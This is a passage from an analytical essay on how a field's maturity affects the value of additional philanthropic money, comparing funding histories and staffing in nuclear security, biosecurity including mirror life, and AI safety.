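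Nunn had already tried to pass a larger aid package that autumn, so he might have found a way to act without the study. The study probably brought the programme forward or improved its design, which could be worth a great deal when thousands of warheads were at stake. Harvard could respond quickly because it already had specialists who knew the senators. A funder starting from nothing in the summer of 1991 would have been too late.

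### How much money does the field receive?

Philanthropic spending on nuclear risk is small and varies a lot from year to year. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
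| Grants ($ million) | 45.9 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 49.8 | 33.5 | 27.2 |

The total fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, mostly before MacArthur announced that it was leaving. Some of this fall may not be real. If the database counts the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded, annual totals will fluctuate, and if foundations report late, totals for the latest years will be too low.

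Toma (2022) used the same database in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* and put the usual total at about $47 million a year. 80,000 Hours gives a range of $57–190 million for 2021, which is two to seven times the figure in the table. The difference presumably depends on which grants are counted as nuclear, so anyone claiming that the field is neglected should say which grants they count.

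The MacArthur Foundation gave about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, roughly a third of Toma's total, though it reportedly put its share at around 45 per cent. Its *Nuclear Challenges* gives a total of $460 million over the three decades before the foundation's last big programme. An earlier count by the foundation, of $443 million in more than 1,700 grants, included work on security in Asia, so some of this money may have had little to do with nuclear weapons.

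### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", programmes that try to achieve transformative change within a fixed time. It wanted a stronger and more stable set of nuclear agreements and institutions by 2025, and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. By 2020 it had invested $100 million.

MacArthur hired the consultants ORS Impact to evaluate the programme. Their report, *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), brings together data they gathered between May 2019 and June 2020. They credited grantees with developing credible policy proposals, contributing to small decreases in the production and storage of nuclear material, and keeping lines of communication open between governments. But they saw no clear route from these results to MacArthur's goals in the time available. In February 2021 MacArthur told its grantees it would wind the programme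 down, and set aside a final $30 million for the next three years.

The evaluation is weak evidence about the value of giving the field more money. ORS Impact asked whether MacArthur's strategy could reach its goals by the chosen dates, so its findings are little help in judging a different strategy. The goals also depended on governments that were becoming less willing to cooperate. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which had received MacArthur grants, says in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* that experts have been working on weapons material since the 1960s and that five to ten years is too short to expect a fundamental change.

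Kimball may be right, but people can defend any unsuccessful programme by asking for more time. Nunn-Lugar suggests that, in years when no treaty can pass, a fairer test is whether grantees have a proposal ready and whether the officials who could adopt it know about it. MacArthur's grantees did reasonably well by that test, since ORS Impact found a "reservoir" of credible proposals.

Some people nevertheless took MacArthur's exit as a warning. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, regards nuclear security as a serious funding gap. A commenter on one of his posts, from the research group SoGive, recalled asking experts whether donors should fill MacArthur's place. Most said yes, though several of them worked for organisations that depend on such donations. A minority replied that MacArthur had arguably left for good reasons. This is the selection objection again, but it applies only partly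 here, because MacArthur rejected a plan with a deadline and a donor without one can reasonably reach a different conclusion.

### What happened to the people it had funded?

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers the programme's last years and draws on 62 interviews, about half of them with grantees. MacArthur gave $12.8 million, half the money covered by the evaluation, to ten established organisations that the field depends on. Nearly half of the ten found some replacement funding, though not necessarily as much as they were losing. Most of the ten were anxious but hopeful, while a couple spoke of a crisis and a couple were confident.

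How much an organisation suffered depended on its other donors. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that his group was very stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who then ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called MacArthur's exit disruptive. Toma's data show that MacArthur had also supported several organisations with few other large funders, and a new donor should have looked at those first.

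Toma, who had worked for an association of peace and security funders, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The interviews show nothing so severe, but they ended in July 2024, when many grantees had only just lost their support. In one early sign of decline, a few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing new people and organisations into the field. Like the postdocs who trained during the NIH boom, some of these newcomers arrived when there was less money to employ them.

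A field that loses its youngest members first can look healthy for years. In a hypothetical field of 400 specialists, 5 per cent leave each year and 20 newcomers replace them. If a funder's exit halves the number of newcomers, the field shrinks by only 7 per cent in three years, to about 370 specialists. It has about 320 after ten years and 270 after twenty. Its senior members keep publishing and testifying, so a count of papers would hardly show the decline until they retired.

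### Who has come since?

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had announced a programme of about $10 million a year that would replace part of MacArthur's funding. Toma therefore expected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, assuming that other funders stayed and Longview kept to its plan. Even then, Longview would not necessarily support the organisations that MacArthur had funded.

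In June 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview, PAX sapiens, Founders Pledge and an anonymous donor invited proposals for a joint fund. Carnegie's *Call for Proposals* (2025) offered between $50,000 and $750,000 over two years. The funders received nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, then joined the group, which opened a second call in April 2026.

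*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026) lists grants to twenty organisations that Carnegie also announced on the day of the first awards. Eight of these grants are Carnegie's contributions to the joint projects, so the two announcements total about $10.7 million rather than $13.6 million, which would count those grants twice. Carnegie now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It has given about $180 million since 1983, much less than MacArthur gave in a similar period.

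Other large foundations have moved to newer subjects. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme from 2008 to 2014 that, like MacArthur's, was meant to be temporary, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for security problems raised by AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. That is $20 million a year, more than MacArthur used to spend on nuclear risk. MacArthur may return in some form, since its president said in 2024 that he was confident it would remain active in peace and security.

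Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the joint fund's first round awarded $5.4 million "from over $68M in promising proposals". If all of those proposals were worth funding, the field could have used another $63 million, which is more than philanthropists usually give it in a year.

That figure is probably too high. Longview is raising money for the same kind of work, several proposals may rely on the same few specialists, and a promising proposal can look worse on closer review. But even if only a quarter of the money requested would have been well spent, the fund could have tripled its grants. A young field rarely has so many applicants ready to start, so nuclear risk's ability to use more money is an advantage of its age, though this doesn't show how much good the extra projects would do.

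### Should a funder count government money?

ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) gives a campaign group's estimate that nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their weapons in 2025, about 2,500 times Toma's philanthropic total. Neither side of the argument over neglectedness should use that number, because it is the cost of having the weapons. Some of the money pays for safety and accurate warning of attacks, which reduce the risk of war, and some may increase the risk. Toma's comparison with $63.4 billion a year of American spending has the same problem, because that figure matches a tenth of the Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projection for nuclear forces.

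Governments also spend money on preventing nuclear war, through diplomacy, intelligence and inspections. 80,000 Hours thinks each nuclear power probably spends billions of dollars a year on this, though it says the amount is hard to know. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had a budget of €361 million in 2016.

Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum argue that, with so much public money already in the field, further spending should have low returns. They say a government would probably have paid for any very good private project already. That follows only if a public dollar and a private dollar achieve roughly the same thing. Their opponents reply that civil society has a different job, which includes advising, criticising and lobbying governments, and that almost nobody pays for it. They assume that governments cannot or will not fund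 this work themselves.

In a simple model, the value of the next philanthropic dollar depends heavily on whether government money can substitute for it. Let G be what governments spend each year on reducing nuclear risk and P what philanthropists spend, and assume logarithmic returns with a scale constant k. If the two are perfect substitutes, the next dollar is worth k/(G + P). If they fund separate work, and civil society's work addresses a share s of the whole problem, the next philanthropic dollar is worth s × k/P.

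Suppose G is $4 billion, and take Toma's $47 million for P. The two answers are then equal when s is about 1.2 per cent. If philanthropy can affect a tenth of the problem, the next private dollar does almost nine times as much good as we would estimate from the combined budget. If it can affect only 0.5 per cent, the dollar does less than half as much good as that estimate. A funder who counts only the philanthropic money must therefore also count only the part of the problem that philanthropy can affect. Dividing the importance of all nuclear risk by $47 million would greatly overstate the value of another private dollar.

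Private money can also make public money more useful. In 1991, for example, a modest-sized study helped direct $400 million in public money. When private funding can do this, a large government budget is a reason to give more, because there is more spending to improve. The benefit depends on how often officials listen and what they would have done otherwise.

Public and private money substitute for each other more in some kinds of work than in others. Governments have paid for technical and strategic research since RAND's early years, so before funding more of it, a foundation should check whether a government would do so anyway. Governments are much less likely to pay for criticism of their own policies. Unofficial talks between rival powers fall in between, since governments cannot hold them themselves but can pay others to.

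Toma gives examples of the work this leaves undone. She knew of only two groups that focus on nuclear weapons and put money into elections and lobbying. In fifteen years, she had seen the field hire a public relations firm once, to help win ratification of the New START treaty between the United States and Russia. The arms maker Lockheed Martin spent $12.8 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2020, equal to about a quarter of all philanthropy on nuclear risk. One reason for the gap is that American donors cannot deduct lobbying from their taxes, a rule unrelated to how much good lobbying does. But Toma admits that nobody knows how well lobbying works on questions of national security.

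MacArthur's exit could help settle the dispute. If governments took over the research and talks it had supported, private and public money are substitutes. Nearly half of its established grantees found new money, but it is unclear from the published summary whether that money came from governments or other foundations. The joint fund could run a second test by tracking the applicants it rejected. If most of the promising ones found public money within two years, another private dollar would have added little. If most dropped their projects, it would still be worth checking whether officials used the work of the applicants the fund supported.

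### What does the field's age add?

An old field can use additional money almost immediately. In 2025 the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and a Harvard centre that grew out of Ford's grants brought together former senior officials of both parties to plan how the United States should prevent more countries from getting nuclear weapons (NTI, 2026). A new field has no retired officials to call on. RAND's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program* takes up to two researchers a year on stipends of $75,000 to $137,000. A donor who wanted to fund a third researcher would not have to create a host institution or find supervisors.

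The field has also already produced a lot of research. ORS Impact called its knowledge base vast and saw producing papers and articles as its main strength, which suggests that another general paper on deterrence would add little. But some of that research concerns a contest between two powers. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon counted four pairs of nuclear-armed competitors, which he called unprecedented, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Three of the joint fund's twelve projects, with a quarter of its money, concern nuclear weapons in space. Additional funding for these newer questions may be worth more than the field's age suggests, particularly since people who already understand warheads and treaties can work on them.

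Established people can also hold a field back. ORS Impact found that the same people had led the nuclear field for decades and that newcomers struggled to find a place in it. MacArthur gave five grantees $4.3 million to challenge the prevailing theory of deterrence, and after two years the theory had not fundamentally changed. Two years is too short to judge such an effort, and the theory may be right. Still, a funder who wants new ideas should be careful about letting only the field's leaders choose the grants.

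Finally, an old field has existing expertise to lose. Toma argues that it is much harder to recreate a field than to maintain one, and the Harvard team of 1991 shows why a ten-year gap could be harmful. But this does not justify preserving everything, and Toma thinks that some organisations should close. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a specialist employed through a three-year funding shortage costs $450,000, and that half of those supported would have stayed anyway. Each specialist retained because of the funding then costs $900,000. If training a replacement costs $600,000 and takes eight years, keeping the specialist makes sense only if having the expertise during those eight years is worth at least another $300,000. It may well be worth that for one of the few people who know how to verify that a warhead is real, but probably not for a commentator on a treaty that many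 others already cover.

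## What does biosecurity show about new problems inside an old field?

Some of the problems that most worry biosecurity funders are much newer than the field. Since the 1970s, most governments have promised not to make biological weapons, and the United States has spent billions of dollars a year on biodefence since 2001. Yet before 2024, hardly anyone worked on the dangers of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules. A funder who judged that problem by the age or budget of biosecurity would have greatly overestimated how much work was being done on it.

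### From a treaty to a federal budget

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that they comply. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2009) called the treaty "toothless" in an account of its own grants. The foundation began funding work on a stronger treaty in 2000, then changed direction when progress continued to lag. In 1998, researchers had founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University, which is now the Center for Health Security.

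In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) reports that federal spending in this area rose from $1.3 billion in the 2001 budget year to $5.0 billion in 2002 and $7.2 billion in 2004. Most of it went on medicines, protective equipment, detection and preparing hospitals. Less than 2 per cent went on preventing states and terrorists from getting biological weapons.

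Much of the money for biodefence also served other purposes. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence from 2001 through the proposed 2014 budget. Only $13.9 billion was for programmes with no other aim, such as research on anthrax vaccines. The rest included basic research on infectious diseases and help for hospitals in any kind of disaster. The total overstates the work done to prepare for biological attacks, but the $13.9 billion leaves out a lot of research that would help in one.

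The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation started its biosecurity programme in 2000, before the anthrax letters, and had spent $44.1 million on it by the time it ended the programme in 2010. The money supported the centre that is now at Johns Hopkins, Interpol's training of police forces, and a well-known report on how terrorists might misuse biological research. The foundation credits the programme with drawing so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000 per cent in those ten years. The anthrax letters are a much better explanation, since federal spending nearly quadrupled in the first budget year after them, while Sloan was spending about $4 million a year. More plausibly, Sloan supported experts whom officials could consult when a crisis came, as the early funders of bioethics had done.

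Few donors replaced Sloan. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, a review from its time as the Open Philanthropy Project, found only one foundation with a dedicated biosecurity programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million on the subject in 2011. Carnegie and MacArthur had also left the field. Many of Sloan's grantees were still at work in 2013, but the centre had come to rely heavily on government grants and contracts.

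Open Philanthropy began working on biosecurity around 2015. In October 2016 it gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $2.7 million for a fellowship for future leaders of the field, and in January 2017 it added $16 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), the larger grant would raise the centre's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million and make it more independent of the government. The grant would also pay for research on pandemics that could become global catastrophes, on which Open Philanthropy knew of "little to no recent work". The centre planned to spend about a third of its budget, or roughly $2.7 million a year, on this research. So although the field received about $6 billion a year in federal money, a few million dollars was a large addition to the work on the worst pandemics.

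### How much money goes to the worst cases now?

The amounts are still very unequal. Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) gives the American health department's spending on vaccines, medicines and other medical defences against emergencies. The total was $6.7 billion in the 2025 budget year, and the president requested the same for 2026, but the division between agencies changed:

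| | 2025, enacted ($ million) | 2026, requested ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (research) | 2,852 | 3,497 | +23% |
| BARDA (late-stage development) | 2,148 | 1,783 | −17% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 | −23% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 440 | 410 | −7% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 261 | 234 | −10% |

The stockpile's budget was already too small to buy everything the department thinks it should hold. The department estimates its needs for 2025–2029 at $66.9 billion, twice what it would receive if funding stayed at the 2026 level. But it made this estimate without considering competing priorities, so the gap doesn't show that another dollar would do much good.

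General public health could face larger cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the CDC's core programmes received $9.2 billion for 2026, almost the same as in 2025, but the Trump administration has proposed $5.5 billion for 2027. It also wants to move several programmes out of the CDC, so the real cut may be smaller than the $3.7 billion difference.

The White House has lost much of its biosecurity expertise. As many as 30 people there worked on biological security by the end of Joe Biden's term, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the team dwindled rapidly after Donald Trump returned to office. A workshop summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) describes a nearly 30-year "boom-and-bust cycle" in the White House's interest in leading on biosecurity. Even in an old field, then, institutions can shrink quickly and may be gone when a new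 problem appears.

Spending on the worst engineered pandemics is harder to measure because budgets don't list it separately. By one rough count from 2024, foundations gave about $1 billion a year to biosecurity in a broad sense, of which about 4 per cent, or $40 million, went to work aimed mainly at the worst cases. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving says it expects its biosecurity team to direct more than $100 million in 2026, with a focus on engineered threats. That would be far above the programme's past average. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives a total of more than $260 million since the programme began, or about $25 million a year. Philanthropic spending on engineered threats in 2025 was probably between $40 million and $100 million. The Hewlett Foundation's new security programme will also cover biotechnology.

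Even $100 million is only about 1.5 per cent of what the health department spends on medical defences. The two budgets overlap in purpose, since a vaccine that scientists can adapt quickly would help against both engineered and natural viruses. But Coefficient Giving puts such vaccines outside its core priorities. It prefers masks, air disinfection, safeguards on dangerous technologies, and advocacy, so relatively little of its money duplicates what the health department already buys.

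### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each, so its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. In the worst case it would spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

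Concern about mirror life dates back to at least 1992. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a set of workshop slides, cites a letter in *Science* from that year, which warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that anyone trying to make it should think about this first. An article in *Wired* raised a similar worry in 2010. Neither led to much, and public funders in the United States, China and Europe later supported research on mirror biology. The attractions of this research included new drugs, new materials and clues to the origin of life, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

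Some of the scientists who had been interested in making mirror organisms later raised the alarm. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a magazine feature, reports that many participants in a 2019 US National Science Foundation meeting had reversed their position by 2024. In December 2024 a group of researchers published a warning in *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. They asked funders to commit to not supporting the creation of mirror life and scientists to pause work towards it, according to the American Association of Immunologists' message to its members (AAI 2025).

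Members of the group also helped to found a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a 2024 grant for talks led by scientists. Sloan had closed its biosecurity programme fourteen years earlier. Coefficient Giving and donors advised by the charity Founders Pledge also supported the new organisation, according to the charity's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

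Much of this money paid for meetings. In 2025, two American universities hosted one with more than 125 attendees, supported by the Dialogues Fund and a grant from the National Institutes of Health, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The Dialogues Fund also arranged conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and at universities in Manchester and Singapore. In September 2025, the US National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request and expense, then published proceedings on the science, the risks and benefits, and how to govern the steps towards mirror bacteria.

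Formal policy has moved more slowly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether any major international non-governmental research funder would adopt specific restrictions or oversight by the end of 2030, and noted that none had yet. Written rules may matter less than whether the few laboratories that could make progress towards mirror bacteria have stopped. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals for training, policy work and international dialogues on mirror life, so it evidently thinks much remains to be done.

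### Did the older field make early money go further?

The warning probably cost donors little because most of the people who wrote it already had jobs. They included specialists in immunology, evolutionary biology and synthetic biology whom universities had trained and were still paying. In an invented example, a report needs three weeks' work from each of 40 such specialists. If their universities keep paying them, a donor might need only $300,000 for meetings and editing. If no such specialists existed, the donor might first have to train ten people for five years at $100,000 a year each, which would cost $5 million and delay the report by five years.

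Society saves less than the donor does, because the specialists would otherwise have done other research. Crediting biosecurity with the whole saving is also misleading, because immunologists and evolutionary biologists would have existed without biosecurity funding, and most new problems have a neighbouring discipline that can supply people.

Biosecurity did contribute some things these sciences lacked, including specialists in the misuse of biology and at least one large grantmaker that already took engineered threats seriously. It had also begun to develop defences that might work against mirror bacteria. Coefficient Giving wants masks and air filters that can protect people even when a pathogen is everywhere in the environment, and gives mirror bacteria as an example of such a pathogen. Few donors would have paid for this equipment to guard against mirror life alone. But masks cannot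 protect crops or wild animals, so keeping anyone from making mirror bacteria is still much more valuable than preparing for them.

The earlier warnings show that an established field doesn't guarantee an organised response to a new problem. When *Wired* published its article in 2010, American civilian biodefence had a budget of more than $5 billion and the centre now at Johns Hopkins was twelve years old, yet no organised effort followed. By 2024 the technology was closer, some of the scientists best placed to develop it had become worried, and donors were willing to pay for a response. We can't tell from one case which of these changes mattered most.

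Scientists in neighbouring fields can also oppose a new field, as they did with cryonics. The warning about mirror life could easily have met similar opposition, but fortunately many of the relevant scientists helped to write it, including some who had hoped to build the organisms.

The older field and its neighbouring sciences probably helped early funding achieve much more in research and in bringing people together. They have helped less with policy. A convention without inspections does little to help detect a secret project, and the White House now has fewer specialists for advocates to talk to than it had in 2024. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* cites a former senior American policymaker who said that work on the worst biological threats would get no funding without philanthropists. This may be an exaggeration, but the large federal budget did not produce the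 response to mirror life.

### At what level should a funder measure maturity?

A funder could date the work on mirror life to the 1972 convention, the 1998 centre or the 2024 report. The most useful starting point depends on how much of the older work helps with the new problem. Let P be the total spent on the new problem, B the total spent on the older field, and f the share of B that paid for work the new problem also needs. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is worth k/(P + fB), where k measures the importance and tractability of the new problem alone.

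This illustration uses Sell and Watson's $78.8 billion for B and assumes that P is $10 million. If none of the older work helps, the next dollar is worth k divided by $10 million. That value falls by a little less than half if one in 10,000 of the older dollars helped, and to about an eightieth if one in 100 did. A funder who dismisses mirror life because "biosecurity is crowded" in effect assumes that every older dollar helped, which makes the next dollar look almost 8,000 times less valuable than if none had.

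f also varies with the kind of work. It is close to zero for deciding which experiments would bring researchers dangerously close to creating mirror bacteria, because anthrax vaccines and hospital training don't help answer that question. It is much higher for making masks or filtering air. A funder should therefore estimate f separately for each project rather than once for the whole problem.

Measuring funding problem by problem can also mislead, because any field looks neglected if it is divided finely enough. Nobody may have funded work on the law of mirror life in Denmark, but that doesn't make it a great opportunity. Most of the legal work would be the same in other countries, so spending there should count too, and the Danish part accounts for only a small share of the importance of the legal problem. It makes sense to treat two problems separately only when money spent on one would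 do little for the other.

People can move to a new problem even when their past work does not help with it. A funder should therefore judge absorptive capacity from all the people and organisations that could take the problem on, but judge how much work remains from the problem's own history. In 2024, scientists had done very little work on mirror life, and many were able to do more. Such a problem is a better opportunity for a donor than an old one with few open questions or a new one that nobody has the training to study.

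## How mature is AI safety, and what does more money do there?

AI safety looks more mature on some of the four measures than on others. Its oldest organisation dates from 2000, but most of the others are less than seven years old. The field has probably received about half of all its funding since the start of 2025. Governments have set up institutes for it, but its charities still depend heavily on one funder.

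### How many people work on it?

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only two organisations from before 2010, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the field consisted of a handful of people in the 2000s. Of the 70 technical groups the analysis lists, 57 date from 2020 or later. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, and MIRI turned from technical research to advocacy in the same year.

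In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety. By September 2025 the estimate was about 1,100, an increase of about 40 per cent a year. Roughly 600 of these people did technical work, such as testing AI systems or studying how they reach their answers, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The number of technical staff doubled in those three years, while the number of non-technical staff grew fivefold, though some of that growth may reflect a more thorough search.

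The count contains some errors. One organisation, Apart Research, appears twice, with 10 workers in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese also had to guess what share of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned transformative AI.

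The omissions are probably larger. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many university researchers and probably much of the field in China. McAleese largely agreed. The true number could easily be twice as high if it includes everyone whose work helps, but the field has almost certainly grown rapidly.

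### How much money does it receive?

Philanthropic money began to arrive in quantity around 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a grant competition for AI safety research. The best recent figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a platform for public grantmaking updated in November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
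|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

On these figures, giving would more than triple in a year, but the 2026 total is probably too high. Some money appears in two rows because funders give to each other. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling on its giving to all causes. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

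Organisations will also spend much less in 2026 than funders promise them that year, because some grants last for several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. These include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI.

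The grants in Manifund's database, which goes back to 2007, total $3.5 billion. The database is incomplete, but it suggests that 2025 and 2026 account for about half or more of the field's total funding to date. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a narrower definition of AI safety and gives a much smaller figure for annual funding, $220 million in 2025.

None of these totals covers what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese's technical list has 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Assuming for illustration that each costs $1 million a year, they would add $90 million a year, excluding computing. Companies also support outside research. In October 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. Manifund leaves this out of its table.

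Most government spending is missing too, including the salaries of about 135 people McAleese counted at the British, American and European Union bodies for AI safety, and American grants of about $1.5 million each for university research. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Philanthropists and AI companies have paid into that fund, so adding it to their totals would count some money twice.

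### The money that may come next

Much larger sums could follow, because shareholders in AI companies have promised to give shares away. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. OpenAI let current and former staff donate shares again in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

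Much of this will go to other causes, such as global health, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Chuzeville built a scenario model to estimate how much might reach AI safety. In the central case, available funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could responsibly use only $920 million. The field's capacity to use money catches up with the available funding in 2033, after about $20 billion has been held back or spent elsewhere.

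Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and part of it is already out of date. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field could use in 2028 under the model. Some of the difference comes from Chuzeville's narrower definition and from the gap between commitments and spending, but the model may also underestimate how quickly organisations can grow. It is more useful for showing that the number of trained people can't multiply in a year the way funding can.

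The source of the money also creates a risk. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for checking AI companies may come to depend on the value of their shares. If those shares fell sharply, AI safety could end up like American medical research after 2003, with many people trained for a field that had stopped growing. Funders could reduce this risk by selling shares early and promising several years of support.

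### How strong are its institutions?

AI safety has many official institutions for a young field. Britain, the United States and the European Union have public bodies that work on it. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a common summary of the evidence. Lawmakers have started to write audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315. By comparison, most American hospitals didn't have ethics committees until bioethics was more than a decade old.

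But some of these institutions are fragile. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* notes that in 2025 the British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", and the American one also dropped the word. The new names don't necessarily mean that the work has changed, but they suggest that governments' priorities can shift quickly. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says that both institutes have struggled to keep staff.

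The field also isn't clearly self-sustaining in Snodin and Kinniment's sense, which requires that it not depend on a few funders. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, provides more than half of the total expected for 2026. Moskovitz also gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year. If the couple stopped giving, companies and governments would presumably still employ safety researchers, but many of the groups that examine companies from outside would be in serious financial trouble.

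### Is the field short of people or money?

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) surveyed the people who were coming. The organisers reported broad agreement that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. They based this on memos that attendees had written, not on a survey question, so the 59 published responses don't show how many people agreed.

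The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers, but one critic guessed that they represented only about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. He also complained that the reading list had promoted some of the opinions that the survey then found. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people probably answered before reading them. Another critic thought that any gathering of this size would mix real leaders with people who merely work in the field. The answers also call for caution because the head of an established organisation sees the posts she can't fill, but rarely sees the projects that never started for lack of money.

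The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, nevertheless agrees with the attendees. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own work. It has 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams, so a budget of $1 billion means about $23 million for each of them. It has responded by shortening its investigations. For example, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Faster decisions let the field grow sooner but leave less time to notice a bad plan.

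Small projects can still run short of money. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the programme funded 33 projects at an average of about $30,000 each. Ninety-one grants of that size would have cost less than $3 million, a tiny fraction of Coefficient Giving's budget. The field as a whole has enough money for such projects, so if they are as good as the reviewers thought, the more likely reason they go unfunded is that nobody with a large budget has time to look at them. A donor who can judge small projects well may therefore do more good than the size of the field suggests.

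### What can money do when people are scarce?

A funder can pay to bring more people into the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 95 grants by November 2026 to help people switch to work on AI safety or biosecurity, averaging about $59,000 each. If half of the recipients switched because of the grant and then stayed (an invented share), each additional worker would cost about $120,000. Myers estimated that getting an established medical scientist to change direction would cost about $4 million. The comparison favours BlueDot because its applicants already wanted to move, but moving willing people is clearly cheap relative to the field's budget.

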